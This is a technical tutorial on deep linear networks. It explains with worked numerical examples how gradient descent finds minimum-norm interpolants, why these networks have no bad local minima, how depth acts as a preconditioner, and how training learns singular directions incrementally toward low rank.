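# What deep linear networks show about how neural networks train, fit their data and generalise

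## What is a deep linear network, and why would anyone train one?

A deep linear network is a neural network without the nonlinear steps. An ordinary network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by a matrix of adjustable numbers, called weights, and then applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result, such as replacing negative values with zero. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs on a set of examples are close to the desired ones. In a deep linear network, the layers only multiply. Multiplying by several matrices in a row is the same as multiplying by one matrix, so a deep linear network can only compute what a single matrix can.

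Fifty matrices multiplied together train differently from a single matrix, and they can learn a different function from the same data. To explain how they differ, we first need the single-matrix case, which is linear regression.

### Fitting with more weights than examples

Linear regression predicts a number y from d input numbers x as a weighted sum w·x. Suppose there are n training examples (x_i, y_i). The empirical risk is the average loss on them, and with squared error as the loss it is

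C(w) = (1/n) Σ_i (w·x_i − y_i)² = (1/n) ‖Xw − y‖²,

where the matrix X has the n inputs as its rows and ‖v‖² means the sum of the squared entries of v.

When examples far outnumber weights, usually no w fits them all and a single w minimises the risk. When weights outnumber examples, the model is overparameterised. There are then fewer equations (n) than unknowns (d), so if no input is a linear combination of the others, infinitely many choices of w bring the risk to exactly zero. These are called interpolating solutions, or interpolants.

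The smallest case has two weights and one example, x = (1, 2) with target y = 5. Every weight vector w on the line w_1 + 2w_2 = 5 fits the example exactly, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). On a new input (1, 0), those three predict 5, 3 and 1. The training data gives no reason to choose one over the others.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that large neural networks are in the same position. They trained an image classifier with about 1.6 million weights on the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR10, which has ten classes. With no penalty or other aid against overfitting, it classified every training picture correctly and about 86 per cent of unseen ones. Then they replaced the labels with random ones and trained again without retuning. Training accuracy was again 100 per cent, but accuracy on unseen pictures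 was 9.8 per cent, no better than guessing. So an inability to fit random labels can't explain why the first network predicted well.

That experiment is ten years old, and the puzzle is only partly solved. Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, report explanations only for simplified models. Most of these concern implicit bias, the tendency of a training procedure to end at some interpolants and not others without any explicit penalty. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) describes implicit bias as the widely suspected reason why overparameterised networks predict well. Linear regression is the only setting where the full explanation takes just a few lines.

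### Where gradient descent ends

Gradient descent moves the weights repeatedly in the direction in which the risk falls fastest, with a step size η. For linear regression one step is

w_{k+1} = w_k − (2η/n) Σ_i (w_k·x_i − y_i) x_i.

Each term of the sum is the input x_i multiplied by a number, the current error on example i, so every update is a linear combination of the training inputs. If the weights start at zero, they stay in the span of those inputs throughout training. With a small enough step size, the weights converge and the risk goes to zero. Their limit ŵ therefore interpolates the training data and lies in the span of the training inputs.

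Now take any other interpolant v. It makes the same prediction as ŵ on every training input, so (v − ŵ)·x_i = 0 for all i. The difference is at right angles to every x_i, and hence to ŵ, which is a combination of them. Pythagoras's theorem gives

‖v‖² = ‖ŵ‖² + ‖v − ŵ‖²,

and every other interpolant is longer than ŵ. Gradient descent from zero ends at the minimum-norm interpolant, the interpolating solution with the smallest sum of squared entries. Zhang and colleagues gave the span argument for stochastic gradient descent, which uses one example at a time, and the same reasoning carries over because each of its steps is a multiple of a single x_i. They also pointed out that the curvature of the risk, a popular way to tell good solutions from bad, is useless here, since in linear regression it is identical at every interpolant.

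In the two-weight example with η = 0.05, the weights start at (0, 0) and move to (0.5, 1), (0.75, 1.5) and then (0.875, 1.75). The error halves at each step as they approach (1, 2). The squared length of (1, 2) is 5, compared with 10 for (3, 1) and 25 for (5, 0).

Where training ends depends on where it starts, because updates cannot change the part of the weights at right angles to all the inputs. Started from (3, 0), the same procedure ends at (3.4, 0.8), the point on the line of interpolants closest to (3, 0). Chou and colleagues prove in general that, under gradient flow, training ends at the interpolant nearest to the start.

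Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. The weights follow a smooth curve w(t) that obeys dw/dt = −∇C(w). In the example, the curve from zero is w(t) = (1 − e^(−10t))·(1, 2). By time 0.05 the flow has covered 39 per cent of the distance to (1, 2). One gradient descent step of size 0.05 covers 50 per cent, and ten steps of size 0.005 cover 40 per cent. A computer can only take finite steps, but a differential equation is often easier to solve than a recursion, so most of the exact theory of deep linear networks is about the flow.

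The minimum-norm criterion picks out one interpolant for given inputs, but it doesn't guarantee that this interpolant predicts well. Zhang and colleagues illustrated this with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where the minimum-norm interpolant had a test error of 1.2 per cent. When they preprocessed the images with wavelets, the error halved, yet the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to about 390. Norms computed from different representations of the images aren't directly comparable, so the increase is only weak evidence against a link between small norm and low error.

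### Ridge regression

The older way to choose among solutions is to put the preference into the objective. Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, were worried about inputs that overlap so heavily that least-squares estimates become unreliable, and they proposed adding small positive amounts to the diagonal of XᵀX. That is the same as minimising the penalised empirical risk

C(w) + λ‖w‖², with the solution w_λ = (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

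where λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. In the example the solution is 5/(5 + λ) times (1, 2). At λ = 1 this is about (0.83, 1.67), which predicts 4.17 where the target is 5; at λ = 0.01 it is (0.998, 1.996). As λ goes to 0 it tends to (1, 2), the minimum-norm interpolant again. The limit holds in general, and *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) takes its name for the estimator, "ridgeless", from it.

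The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that for any penalty λ > 0, gradient descent reaches the ridge solution from any starting point, and that this solution's predictions differ from the ridgeless ones by an amount proportional to λ when λ is small. Convergence can be slow, though. If we start from (3, 0) again, with η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, the error on the training example halves at every step, so within a dozen steps the weights are close to (3.4, 0.8). The part of the weights at right angles to the data is multiplied by 0.999 at each step, so it takes about 700 steps to halve as the weights drift along the interpolants towards the shortest one.

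For one layer, then, a vanishing penalty and a zero start lead to the same place. With more layers the two can come apart.

### Several matrices in place of one

A deep linear network has L weight matrices, with L at least 2, and computes

f(x) = W_L W_{L−1} … W_1 x.

The network's end-to-end matrix is the product A = W_L…W_1. The output may now be a vector, and the empirical risk is C(A) = (1/n) Σ_i ‖Ax_i − y_i‖². Fitting each row of A is a separate linear regression, so the minimum-norm interpolant becomes the interpolating matrix with the smallest sum of squared entries.

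For example, let W_1 be the row (1, 2), which turns two inputs into one hidden number, and let W_2 be the column (2, 1), which turns that number into two outputs. The end-to-end matrix has rows (2, 4) and (1, 2). It maps the input (1, 2) to (10, 5), which is five times as long, and the perpendicular input (2, −1) to zero.

Every matrix stretches a set of perpendicular input directions, each by its own factor, onto perpendicular output directions. The stretching factors are called singular values, and the rank is the number of them that are not zero. Here they are 5 and 0, so the rank is 1. Their squares always add up to the sum of the squared entries of the matrix, in this case 4 + 16 + 1 + 4 = 25. Changing the last entry from 2 to 2.1 raises the rank to 2, but the singular values only change to roughly 5.04 and 0.04. Because small changes like this can alter the rank, theorists mostly follow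 the singular values and speak of matrices that are nearly low-rank.

A linear network with a hidden layer of width one can only represent matrices of rank at most 1. To avoid this restriction, Cohen and Razin (2024), in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*, assume that every hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers. The network can then represent every linear map, as a single matrix can.

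Weight decay, or the L2 penalty, can also be used in a deep linear network, but it applies to the factors and not to A itself. If θ denotes all the weights of all the layers together, the penalised objective is C(A) + λ‖θ‖². Under plain gradient descent, the penalty amounts to multiplying every weight by 1 − 2ηλ at each step, which explains the name. In the simplest deep linear network, f(x) = w_2w_1x, each layer has a single weight. The weights (2, 3) and (1, 6) both compute 6x, but their penalties are 13λ and 37λ, whereas a single weight of 6 would have a penalty of 36λ.

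### Two meanings of "linear"

Theorists also study linearised networks, and the similar name invites confusion. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, separate the two by asking what the model is linear in. A deep linear network is linear in the data x and nonlinear in the weights, because it multiplies weights by one another. A linearised network is the reverse. It takes an ordinary nonlinear network and keeps only the first-order change around the initial weights θ_0:

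f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ_0) + ∇f(x; θ_0)·(θ − θ_0),

where ∇f is the gradient with respect to the weights. As a function of x this can be as crooked as the original network. As a function of θ it is a straight line.

The two-weight chain, linearised around (2, 3), multiplies x by 6 + 3(w_1 − 2) + 2(w_2 − 3). At (2.1, 3.1) this factor is 6.5 and the true one is 6.51, but at (4, 6) they are 18 and 24. The linearised network is accurate only while the weights stay near their starting values. Training is called lazy when they do, and rich when the internal features change substantially. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which the same network of 200 hidden units trains in either way, depending only on a constant that multiplies its output. With a constant of 30 the weights hardly move, and with 0.1 they grow and line up with the features of the target.

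A linearised network is linear in its weights, so training it on squared error is linear regression with ∇f(x; θ_0) as the input. The span argument still applies, so gradient descent ends at the interpolating weights closest to θ_0. This makes linearised networks very tractable, but their features are fixed. Deep linear networks keep the interaction between layers but compute only linear functions of the data.

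### Why bother

*Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* (Baldi and Hornik, 1989) begins by noting that people found linear units uninteresting because they compute only linear functions and several layers of them are equivalent to one. Baldi and Hornik studied linear networks anyway, partly because nobody then had an analytical result on why training real networks seemed to get caught in bad local minima so rarely. They analysed the shape of the risk. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) analysed the course of training, and solved the gradient flow equations exactly for certain starting weights.

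The collapse into one matrix also makes the model useful. In an ordinary network, adding layers changes both what the network can represent and how it trains, so it is hard to tell which change caused a given effect. A deep linear network of sufficient width represents the same functions at every depth, so any difference from linear regression must come from the layered parameterisation. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) likewise presents these networks as a tractable model of what depth specifically does to learning. However, they fit complicated real data poorly, as Saxe and colleagues acknowledge, and extending a finding to nonlinear networks requires a separate argument.

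The chain of two weights is enough to see depth at work. Train it on one example, x = 1 with target 6, and write a = w_2w_1, so that the risk is (a − 6)². For a single weight a, gradient flow gives da/dt = −C′(a). For the chain, each weight's gradient contains the other weight as a factor, and the product rule gives

da/dt = −(w_1² + w_2²) C′(a).

The speed at which the function changes now depends on the individual weights, not only on their product. The pairs (2, 1) and (20, 0.1) both compute 2x, but the function changes eighty times as fast with the second pair. This is why theorists care whether the layers' weights are similar in size, a property called balancedness. From a small start such as (0.1, 0.1), the chain moves at about a fiftieth of the speed of the single weight. If both weights are exactly zero, the chain does not move, even though the risk there is 36 and any pair of weights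 whose product is 6 would reduce the risk to zero.

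## Why does gradient descent succeed although the loss is not convex?

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. The risk of linear regression is convex, so any point where its gradient is zero is a global minimum. This is not true of the two-weight chain, where the gradient is zero when both weights are zero, so gradient descent started there never moves. Gradient descent nevertheless often trains deep linear networks to the lowest possible risk. Without weight decay, this is mostly because the risk has no local minima except global ones, and because gradient flow conserves a relation between neighbouring layers that makes the path of training predictable.

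### Two weights and a hyperbola

Take one example with input 1 and target 1, and call the two weights a and b. Up to a factor of ½, the risk is

f(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)².

Every pair with ab = 1 is a global minimum. These pairs form a hyperbola with one branch through (1, 1) and the other through (−1, −1). f is 0 at both points but ½ at the origin, which is halfway between them, so f is not convex. The gradient is ((ab − 1)b, (ab − 1)a), which is zero only on the hyperbola and at the origin. Starting from the origin, f falls along the line a = b and rises along a = −b. The origin is therefore a saddle, a point with zero gradient where nearby values of f are lower in some directions and higher in others.

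Under gradient flow, da/dt = (1 − ab)b and db/dt = (1 − ab)a. Multiplying the first equation by a and the second by b makes their right-hand sides equal, so a² and b² change at the same rate and a² − b² stays constant throughout training. A flow that starts at (a, b) = (2, 0) therefore keeps a² − b² = 4 and reaches ab = 1 near (2.06, 0.49). Most of the change is in b because its rate of change is proportional to a, which is large, while the rate for a is proportional to b, which stays small.

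We can also use the conserved quantity to find which starts fail. Of the curves on which it is constant, only the lines a = b and a = −b pass through the saddle at the origin. The flow moves away from the saddle on a = b, but on a = −b a start such as (0.5, −0.5) converges to it. *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2018) gives the mirror image of this case. A random start almost surely misses the line a = −b, and the flow then reaches the hyperbola.

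Gradient descent with finite steps conserves a² − b² only approximately. Each step multiplies it by 1 − η²(ab − 1)². Starting at (a, b) = (2, 0) with η = 0.1, a² − b² falls from 4 to about 3.94.

### No bad local minima

Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989 that a linear network with one hidden layer has no local minima except global ones. They assumed equal numbers of inputs and outputs, a hidden layer narrower than both, and some regularity of the data. They also conjectured, without proof, that the same is true at any depth. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved the conjecture for squared error and layers of any widths. With the inputs as the rows of X and the targets as the rows of Y, the conditions are:

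- XᵀX and XᵀY have full rank, and there are at least as many inputs as outputs.
- The matrix YᵀX(XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY has distinct eigenvalues.

Every local minimum is then global, and every other point with zero gradient is a saddle.

The first condition excludes overparameterised problems, because XᵀX can only have full rank if there are at least as many examples as inputs. Laurent and von Brecht's *Deep linear neural networks with arbitrary loss* (2017) requires no condition on the data and covers every convex differentiable loss, provided that each hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and the output. The loss must be differentiable because a convex loss with kinks can produce bad local minima even with only two layers.

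The idea of the proof is easiest to see when all the matrices are square. Suppose the weights are at a local minimum and the product W_L…W_2 is invertible. Then small changes to W_1 alone can move A slightly in any direction. None of these moves lowers the risk, so A is a local minimum of C(A), and because C is convex, it is a global one. If the product is not invertible, Kawaguchi shows that at any candidate for a local minimum, arbitrarily small changes to the weights can restore the rank without changing the risk. The new point is still a local minimum, so the first argument applies to it. In the chain, the same method shows that the origin is not a local minimum. Moving from (0, 0) to (ε, 0) leaves the risk at ½, and from there a change in b lowers it.

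When a hidden layer is narrow, A can't move in every direction. Lu and Kawaguchi's *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima* (2017) handles this by comparing the network with a single matrix of limited rank. Each local minimum of the network corresponds to a local minimum of that simpler problem, where every local minimum is global.

These theorems do not rule out saddles. At the origin of the two-weight chain, the risk curves downwards along a = b, falling like ½ − ε² at the point (ε, ε). With three weights the risk is ½(abc − 1)², which falls only like ½ − ε³ at (ε, ε, ε). All its second derivatives are zero at the origin, so the origin has no direction of negative curvature, even though it is not a minimum. Kawaguchi proves that networks with two weight matrices have no saddles of this kind and that deeper ones do, but only where the product of the inner matrices W_{L−1}…W_2 has lost rank. The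 general results on how gradient methods escape saddles rely on negative curvature, so they do not cover these saddles. With three or more layers, a proof that training succeeds therefore has to follow the path that training takes, because knowing the shape of the risk is not enough.

### What gradient flow conserves

The conservation of a² − b² carries over to matrices. Write A = P W_j Q, where P is the product of the layers above layer j and Q the product of those below. Let ∇C(A) be the gradient of the risk with respect to the entries of A. The chain rule gives

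dW_j/dt = −Pᵀ ∇C(A) Qᵀ.

Now write the same equation for layer j + 1 and multiply it from the left by W_{j+1}ᵀ. The factor W_{j+1}ᵀ completes the upper product to Pᵀ, and the lower product contributes an extra W_jᵀ on the right, so

W_{j+1}ᵀ (dW_{j+1}/dt) = (dW_j/dt) W_jᵀ.

Adding the transpose to each side turns the left into the rate of change of W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} and the right into that of W_jW_jᵀ. Their difference,

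W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} − W_jW_jᵀ,

is therefore constant in time. The derivation uses nothing about the data and only the differentiability of the loss. The law is connected to a symmetry: inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between two layers changes both layers but leaves A alone. Pfaff and Uhlenbeck (2026), in *The Continuum Limit of the Deep Linear Network*, identify the conserved differences with what geometers call the moment map of this symmetry.

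If all the differences are zero, the layers are balanced. Neighbouring layers then have the same non-zero singular values, and the output directions of one layer coincide with the input directions of the next. Matching singular values therefore multiply in the product A, so a non-zero singular value σ of A appears as σ^{1/L} in every layer. Small starting weights make the layers approximately balanced. If the two weights of the chain start no larger than 0.01 in size, their squares differ by at most 0.0001, and this difference stays fixed while the weights grow to about 1.

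### Depth as a preconditioner

For balanced layers the whole network obeys a single equation in A, which Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018), in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, derived. The product rule expresses dA/dt as a sum over layers, and balancedness turns the partial products into powers of A:

dA/dt = −Σ_{j=1}^{L} (AAᵀ)^{(L−j)/L} ∇C(A) (AᵀA)^{(j−1)/L}.

For L = 1 this is ordinary gradient flow on the convex risk. For L ≥ 2 the network still follows the gradient of the convex risk, but a preconditioner, a matrix that rescales the gradient differently in different directions, acts on it first. Let u_r and v_s be the output and input directions of A with singular values σ_r and σ_s. The part of the gradient along u_r v_sᵀ gets multiplied by

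Σ_{j=1}^{L} σ_r^{2(L−j)/L} σ_s^{2(j−1)/L}.

With two layers, this factor is σ_r + σ_s. If A has singular values 4 and 0.01, the gradient is multiplied by 8 along the strong direction and by 0.02 along the weak one, a ratio of 400. With three layers, the factors are about 19 and 0.0065, a ratio of nearly 3,000. Directions that are already large in A move faster, which affects the order in which the network learns them.

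The equation does not depend on the widths of the hidden layers. Arora, Cohen and Hazan checked this on a regression problem with 2,565 gas-sensor measurements of 128 features each. Networks with hidden layers of width 1 and width 100 converged at similar speeds, and a single matrix trained with the preconditioner reproduced the curves of the two- and three-layer networks. They also proved that, for a single output and more than two layers, no change to the objective can reproduce the preconditioner's effect, because the preconditioned gradient is not the gradient of any function.

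### When training provably reaches the minimum

The preconditioner can stall training only if it shrinks to zero, which requires A to lose rank. *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Arora, Golowich and colleagues, 2018) uses this to prove that, under certain conditions, training does not stall. It assumes whitened inputs, meaning inputs transformed so that their covariance is the identity. The risk is then ‖A − Φ‖² plus a constant, where Φ is the best linear map and ‖·‖² sums the squared entries. It also assumes that the layers start approximately balanced and that the initial A is closer to Φ than any rank-deficient matrix is, by a margin c > 0. Because the risk only falls, A keeps at least this margin, so its smallest singular value stays at least c.

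Gradient descent with a small enough step then converges linearly, meaning the remaining error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. For exactly balanced layers and gradient flow, the argument in Cohen and Razin bounds the loss's excess over its minimum at time t by the initial excess times exp(−4c^{2−2/L} t). At c = 0.1, the rate 4c^{2−2/L} is 0.4 with two layers and about 0.06 with ten.

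In the chain with target 1, the margin condition means that the initial product ab lies strictly between 0 and 2. Training fails from the start (0.5, −0.5), which is perfectly balanced but violates the margin condition because its product is negative. The start (2, 0) has a product of zero and fails both conditions, but training still succeeds, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary for a particular start to succeed. Arora, Golowich and colleagues show that training can fail if either condition is dropped.

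When a network has one output and small random initial weights, the margin condition holds with probability close to one half. Small weights also help with balance, but they make the margin tiny and training slow. *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Du and Hu, 2019) points out that with many inputs and outputs, a random start has the required initial risk with exponentially small probability. So this guarantee explains the mechanism well, but not why ordinary random starts work in large networks.

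Shamir showed that gradient descent can fail to train a deep linear network in a reasonable number of steps. He studied networks in which every layer is a single weight, drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the usual scaling for this width. Such a weight has an average absolute value of about 0.8, so the product of fifty of them has an average absolute value of about 0.00001. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the product of all the others, so every step is tiny. For a loss such as (w_1⋯w_L + 1)², the number of steps needed grows exponentially with depth, with probability approaching 1 as depth increases.

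Starting every weight near 1 does not help in this problem, because the target is −1 and the product must pass through zero to reach it. The weights stay on the plateau for an exponentially long time before one of them turns negative. Shamir's experiments with 25 × 25 matrices, up to eight layers and the negative identity as the target suggest that the slowdown is not limited to layers with a single weight.

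Wide layers avoid the problem. Du and Hu proved that gradient descent converges linearly from a standard Gaussian initialisation if the hidden layers' width grows roughly in proportion to the depth L. The required width also depends on the number of outputs and on the rank and conditioning of the inputs. Training takes about as many steps as linear regression. Random fluctuations average out in a wide layer, so the product of the layers neither vanishes nor explodes. The network then trains much like a linear regression whose input covariance is L times as large.

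This is consistent with the end-to-end equation, in which width plays no role, because that equation assumes balance and wide Gaussian layers at the usual scale are not balanced. Hu, Xiao and Pennington (2020), in *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks*, proved that if the weights start as random orthogonal matrices, the necessary width doesn't grow with depth. The singular values of an orthogonal matrix are all 1, so a product of any number of orthogonal matrices preserves lengths exactly. Some width is still needed, because when each layer is a single weight, "orthogonal" means +1 or −1, and Shamir notes that an unlucky sign can prevent convergence.

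### Where depth speeds training up

Arora, Cohen and Hazan found in 2018 that the effect of depth on training speed depends on the loss. They tuned the step size separately for each model on the gas-sensor data. Two and three layers were slightly slower than one with squared error, but much faster with the fourth power of the error. That loss is steep far from the minimum and nearly flat close to it, so a single matrix needs a small step size to avoid diverging at the start, and then makes slow progress near the minimum. In a deep network the preconditioner is small at first and grows with A, so the steps are small where the loss is steep and become larger where it flattens.

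The gain was limited. Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts its step sizes, was considerably faster on a single matrix than plain gradient descent was on the deep networks. Starting from near zero, a four-layer network made no visible progress for about 65,000 steps, and an eight-layer one had still made none after 100,000. Both improved immediately when started from the identity.

For squared error, Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks*, have since found a case in which depth does help. They consider one output and inputs whose variance along the i-th direction falls as i^{−a}, while the target weight on that direction falls as i^{−b}. The difficulty of the task depends on p = (a + 2b − 1)/a. When p is below 1, much of the target lies along directions in which the inputs barely vary. The risk, measured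 on the whole input distribution, then falls with training time t as

t^{−pL/(1 + p(L−1))},

an exponent that improves with every added layer and approaches 1. On easy tasks, with p above 1, it falls as t^{−p} at every depth.

The reason is again the preconditioner, whose overall size is ‖A‖^{2−2/L} when the network has one output and balanced layers. If τ is a rescaled time that advances at this rate relative to training time t, the risk falls as τ^{−p} at every depth. On easy tasks ‖A‖ levels off, so τ eventually grows in proportion to t and the risk falls as t^{−p}. On difficult tasks ‖A‖² keeps growing as τ^{1−p}, so τ speeds up, and it speeds up more in deeper networks. Solving for τ in terms of t gives the formula above.

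The price comes at the beginning, when A is tiny and the same factor holds the network back. If s is the scale of the initial weights, the time to get away from the origin grows like log(1/s) for two layers and like s^{−(L−2)} for more. Ignoring constants, with s = 0.01 and p = 0.5:

| Layers | Time to leave the origin | Exponent of the later decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.67 |
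| 3 | 100 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.80 |

In the later phase, reducing the risk a thousandfold requires the training time to grow by a factor of a million with one layer and ten thousand with three. Starting at the standard scale s = 1 removes most of the initial delay, and Watanabe and colleagues prove that the improved exponents still hold at this scale for difficult tasks. However, these exponents appear only when the number of inputs is large, and deeper networks need more inputs. On a regression task built from CIFAR-5M, a large set of small images for which p is about 0.48, the risk of their linear networks fell faster with each added layer.

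The theorem is about gradient flow, where time is not measured in steps. The growth of ‖A‖ speeds up the slow directions but also multiplies the curvature along the fast ones, so a fixed step size must be small enough for the largest ‖A‖ that training reaches. How much of the speedup remains for gradient descent with finite steps and a finite sample is still an open question.

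## In what order does a linear network learn, and why does that favour low rank?

The preconditioner speeds up learning in directions where the end-to-end matrix is already large, so a deep linear network initialised with small weights learns the directions of its target one after another, strongest first. If training stops partway, or if a few directions are enough to fit the data, the end-to-end matrix is approximately low rank. With two layers, the learning curve of each direction has an exact formula.

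### The learning curve of one direction

Suppose again that the inputs are whitened, so that the risk is ‖A − Φ‖² plus a constant. Split the best linear map Φ into its singular directions,

Φ = Σ_k ρ_k u_k v_kᵀ.

The strength ρ_k is the singular value that belongs to the input direction v_k and the output direction u_k. As an example, let Φ have three directions with strengths 2, 1 and 0.5. If we halve the risk, which changes only the unit of time, gradient flow for two layers is

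dW_1/dt = W_2ᵀ(Φ − W_2W_1), dW_2/dt = (Φ − W_2W_1)W_1ᵀ.

In general the directions interfere with each other, because they share the same hidden units. Saxe and colleagues removed the interference by choosing starting weights that are aligned with the target. W_1 sends each v_k to a hidden direction of its own, scaled by b, and W_2 sends that hidden direction on to u_k, scaled by a. Gradient flow preserves this arrangement, so each direction behaves like a separate two-weight chain with target ρ, whose product changes at a speed proportional to a² + b². If a and b start equal, they stay equal, because the flow conserves a² − b². The factor a² + b² is then 2s, where s = ab is the strength learned so far, and s obeys

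ds/dt = 2s(ρ − s).

Growth is slow when s is near zero and slow again when s is near ρ. Dividing by s(ρ − s) and integrating shows that ln(s/(ρ − s)) rises at the constant rate 2ρ. From a starting strength s_0, therefore,

s(t) = ρ / (1 + (ρ/s_0 − 1)e^(−2ρt)).

This S-shaped curve is a logistic curve. It reaches half of ρ at time ln(ρ/s_0 − 1)/(2ρ). With s_0 = 0.001, this time is about 1.9 for the direction of strength 2, 3.5 for strength 1 and 6.2 for strength 0.5. The climb from 10 to 90 per cent of ρ takes about 2.2/ρ.

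A single matrix trained on the same risk follows dA/dt = Φ − A. From zero, every direction grows as ρ(1 − e^(−t)), and all of them reach half strength together at time 0.69. The singular values of the two models compare as follows:

| Time | Two layers | One layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05, 0.01, 0.00 | 1.26, 0.63, 0.32 |
| 2.5 | 1.83, 0.13, 0.01 | 1.84, 0.92, 0.46 |
| 4.5 | 2.00, 0.89, 0.08 | 1.98, 0.99, 0.49 |
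| 9 | 2.00, 1.00, 0.47 | 2.00, 1.00, 0.50 |

Small random weights come close to the aligned start on their own. While the weights are tiny, W_2W_1 is negligible next to Φ, so the flow equations become linear. The parts of the two layers that match along direction k then grow like e^(ρ_k t), and the parts that don't match shrink. Saxe and colleagues checked this on 32 mutually orthogonal inputs, each paired with 1,000 output features generated from a branching tree. Simulations from small random weights followed the formula reasonably well, with some delay because the directions interfered with each other at first.

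If the inputs are not whitened, a single matrix also learns in a particular order, but the target doesn't affect that order. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, derive this for a network in which each input has its own chain of two weights. In the single-layer model, the learning rate for an input is its variance, and in the two-layer model it is twice the variance times the target weight. If one input has variance 4 and target weight 0.1, and another has variance 1 and target weight 1, the single-layer model learns the first input four times as fast as the second. The two-layer rates are 0.8 and 2, so that model learns the second input faster.

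### From saddle to saddle

In the whitened problem, the gradient is zero whenever each direction has either its full strength or none. With three directions, there are eight such end-to-end matrices. The one with all three directions gives the global minimum, and the other seven belong to saddles. Gradient flow from a small initialisation passes near three of these saddles, whose end-to-end matrices have ranks 0, 1 and 2. At these saddles, the risk exceeds its minimum by 5.25, 1.25 and 0.25 respectively.

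With s_0 = 0.001 the stages still overlap. Reducing s_0 to 0.000001 moves the half-strength times to 3.6, 6.9 and 13.1, while each climb takes as long as before. The waits between climbs grow like ln(1/s_0), so when s_0 is very small the risk curve becomes a staircase of long plateaus and short drops.

The account above assumes whitened inputs and squared error. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, dropped both assumptions and allowed any twice-differentiable convex loss. They drew the weights from a Gaussian, multiplied them by a factor α, and studied gradient flow as α goes to 0. In the limit, the flow leaves the origin along a path that a network of width one would take, and approaches a saddle where every layer has rank one. It follows the strongest singular direction of the gradient at zero, which for squared error is the direction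 of strongest correlation between inputs and outputs. If this direction is unique, the result holds with probability 1 for two and three layers. For deeper networks, the proof only guarantees a probability of at least one half, because the flow might get stuck near the origin.

Jacot and colleagues conjecture that the later stages repeat the pattern, with the flow settling near the solution of a width-one network, escaping to that of a width-two network, and so on until it fits the data. This would amount to a greedy search for a low-rank solution. Their proof stops at the first saddle because the flow might arrive there along an exceptional direction from which it can't escape properly, which has not yet been ruled out, and because with three or more layers the risk has a more complicated shape around the rank-one saddle than around the origin. The conjecture agreed with their simulation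 of a four-layer network of width 100 that had to recover a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 3 from some of its entries. The training loss had three plateaus, and the greedy search reproduced the path between them. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) studies the first escape in networks with nonlinear layers.

### What a third layer adds

For L balanced and aligned layers, the preconditioner multiplies the gradient along a direction of strength s by L·s^(2−2/L), so the learning curve obeys

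ds/dt = L s^(2−2/L) (ρ − s).

In a two-layer network, a direction's strength s grows near zero at a rate proportional to s, so the growth is exponential. With three layers the rate is proportional to s^(4/3), so growth is slower while s is small and then speeds up more abruptly. For s_0 = 0.001 and three layers, the directions in the example reach half strength at times of about 4.7, 9.1 and 17.8. When the strongest direction is 90 per cent learned, the next one has reached 12 per cent of its final strength in the two-layer network and 0.8 per cent in the three-layer one.

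Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, studied how small the starting value s_0 must be for the stages of learning to separate. They call the learning of two directions incremental if, at some moment, the stronger one has almost converged and the weaker one has barely moved. They proved that the largest s_0 that allows this depends on r, the ratio of the stronger direction's strength to the weaker's. As r approaches 1, this largest s_0 shrinks exponentially in 1/(r − 1) for two layers, but only like (r − 1)^(L/(L−2)) for L ≥ 3 layers.

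The difference is large in practice. Suppose the strengths are 1.25 and 1, and the first must reach 90 per cent of its final value while the second is at 10 per cent or less. The equation above then gives s_0 of about 0.000000001 for two layers and 0.001 for three. Each weight must start near 0.00003 in the two-layer network but can start at 0.1 in the three-layer one. The sequence may therefore be hard to see in two-layer networks with ordinary small starting weights. Gissin and colleagues proved a similar exponential condition for two layers under gradient descent with finite steps.

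The exponent L/(L − 2) is 3 for three layers, 2 for four, and approaches 1 as layers are added, so most of the gain comes with the third layer. The delay also stays finite as the network gets deeper if s_0, the strength of the whole product, is held fixed. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks with 2 to 99 weight matrices on MNIST from aligned starts with s_0 = 0.001, tuning the step size at each depth, and found that the number of steps levelled off as depth increased. Shamir's networks are exponentially slow, but their initial product shrinks with every added layer, so the two results are consistent.

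### Stopping early

The table above also shows that early stopping shrinks every direction of the single matrix by the same factor, whereas in the two-layer network it keeps most of the strongest direction and nearly removes the others. At time 2.5 both models have learned 92 per cent of the strongest direction. The single matrix then has singular values 1.84, 0.92 and 0.46, so it is a scaled-down copy of Φ. Ridge regression with λ of about 0.09 would give the same matrix. The two-layer network has singular values 1.83, 0.13 and 0.01, which makes it close to the best rank-one approximation of Φ. Its exact rank is still 3, because no singular value is ever exactly zero.

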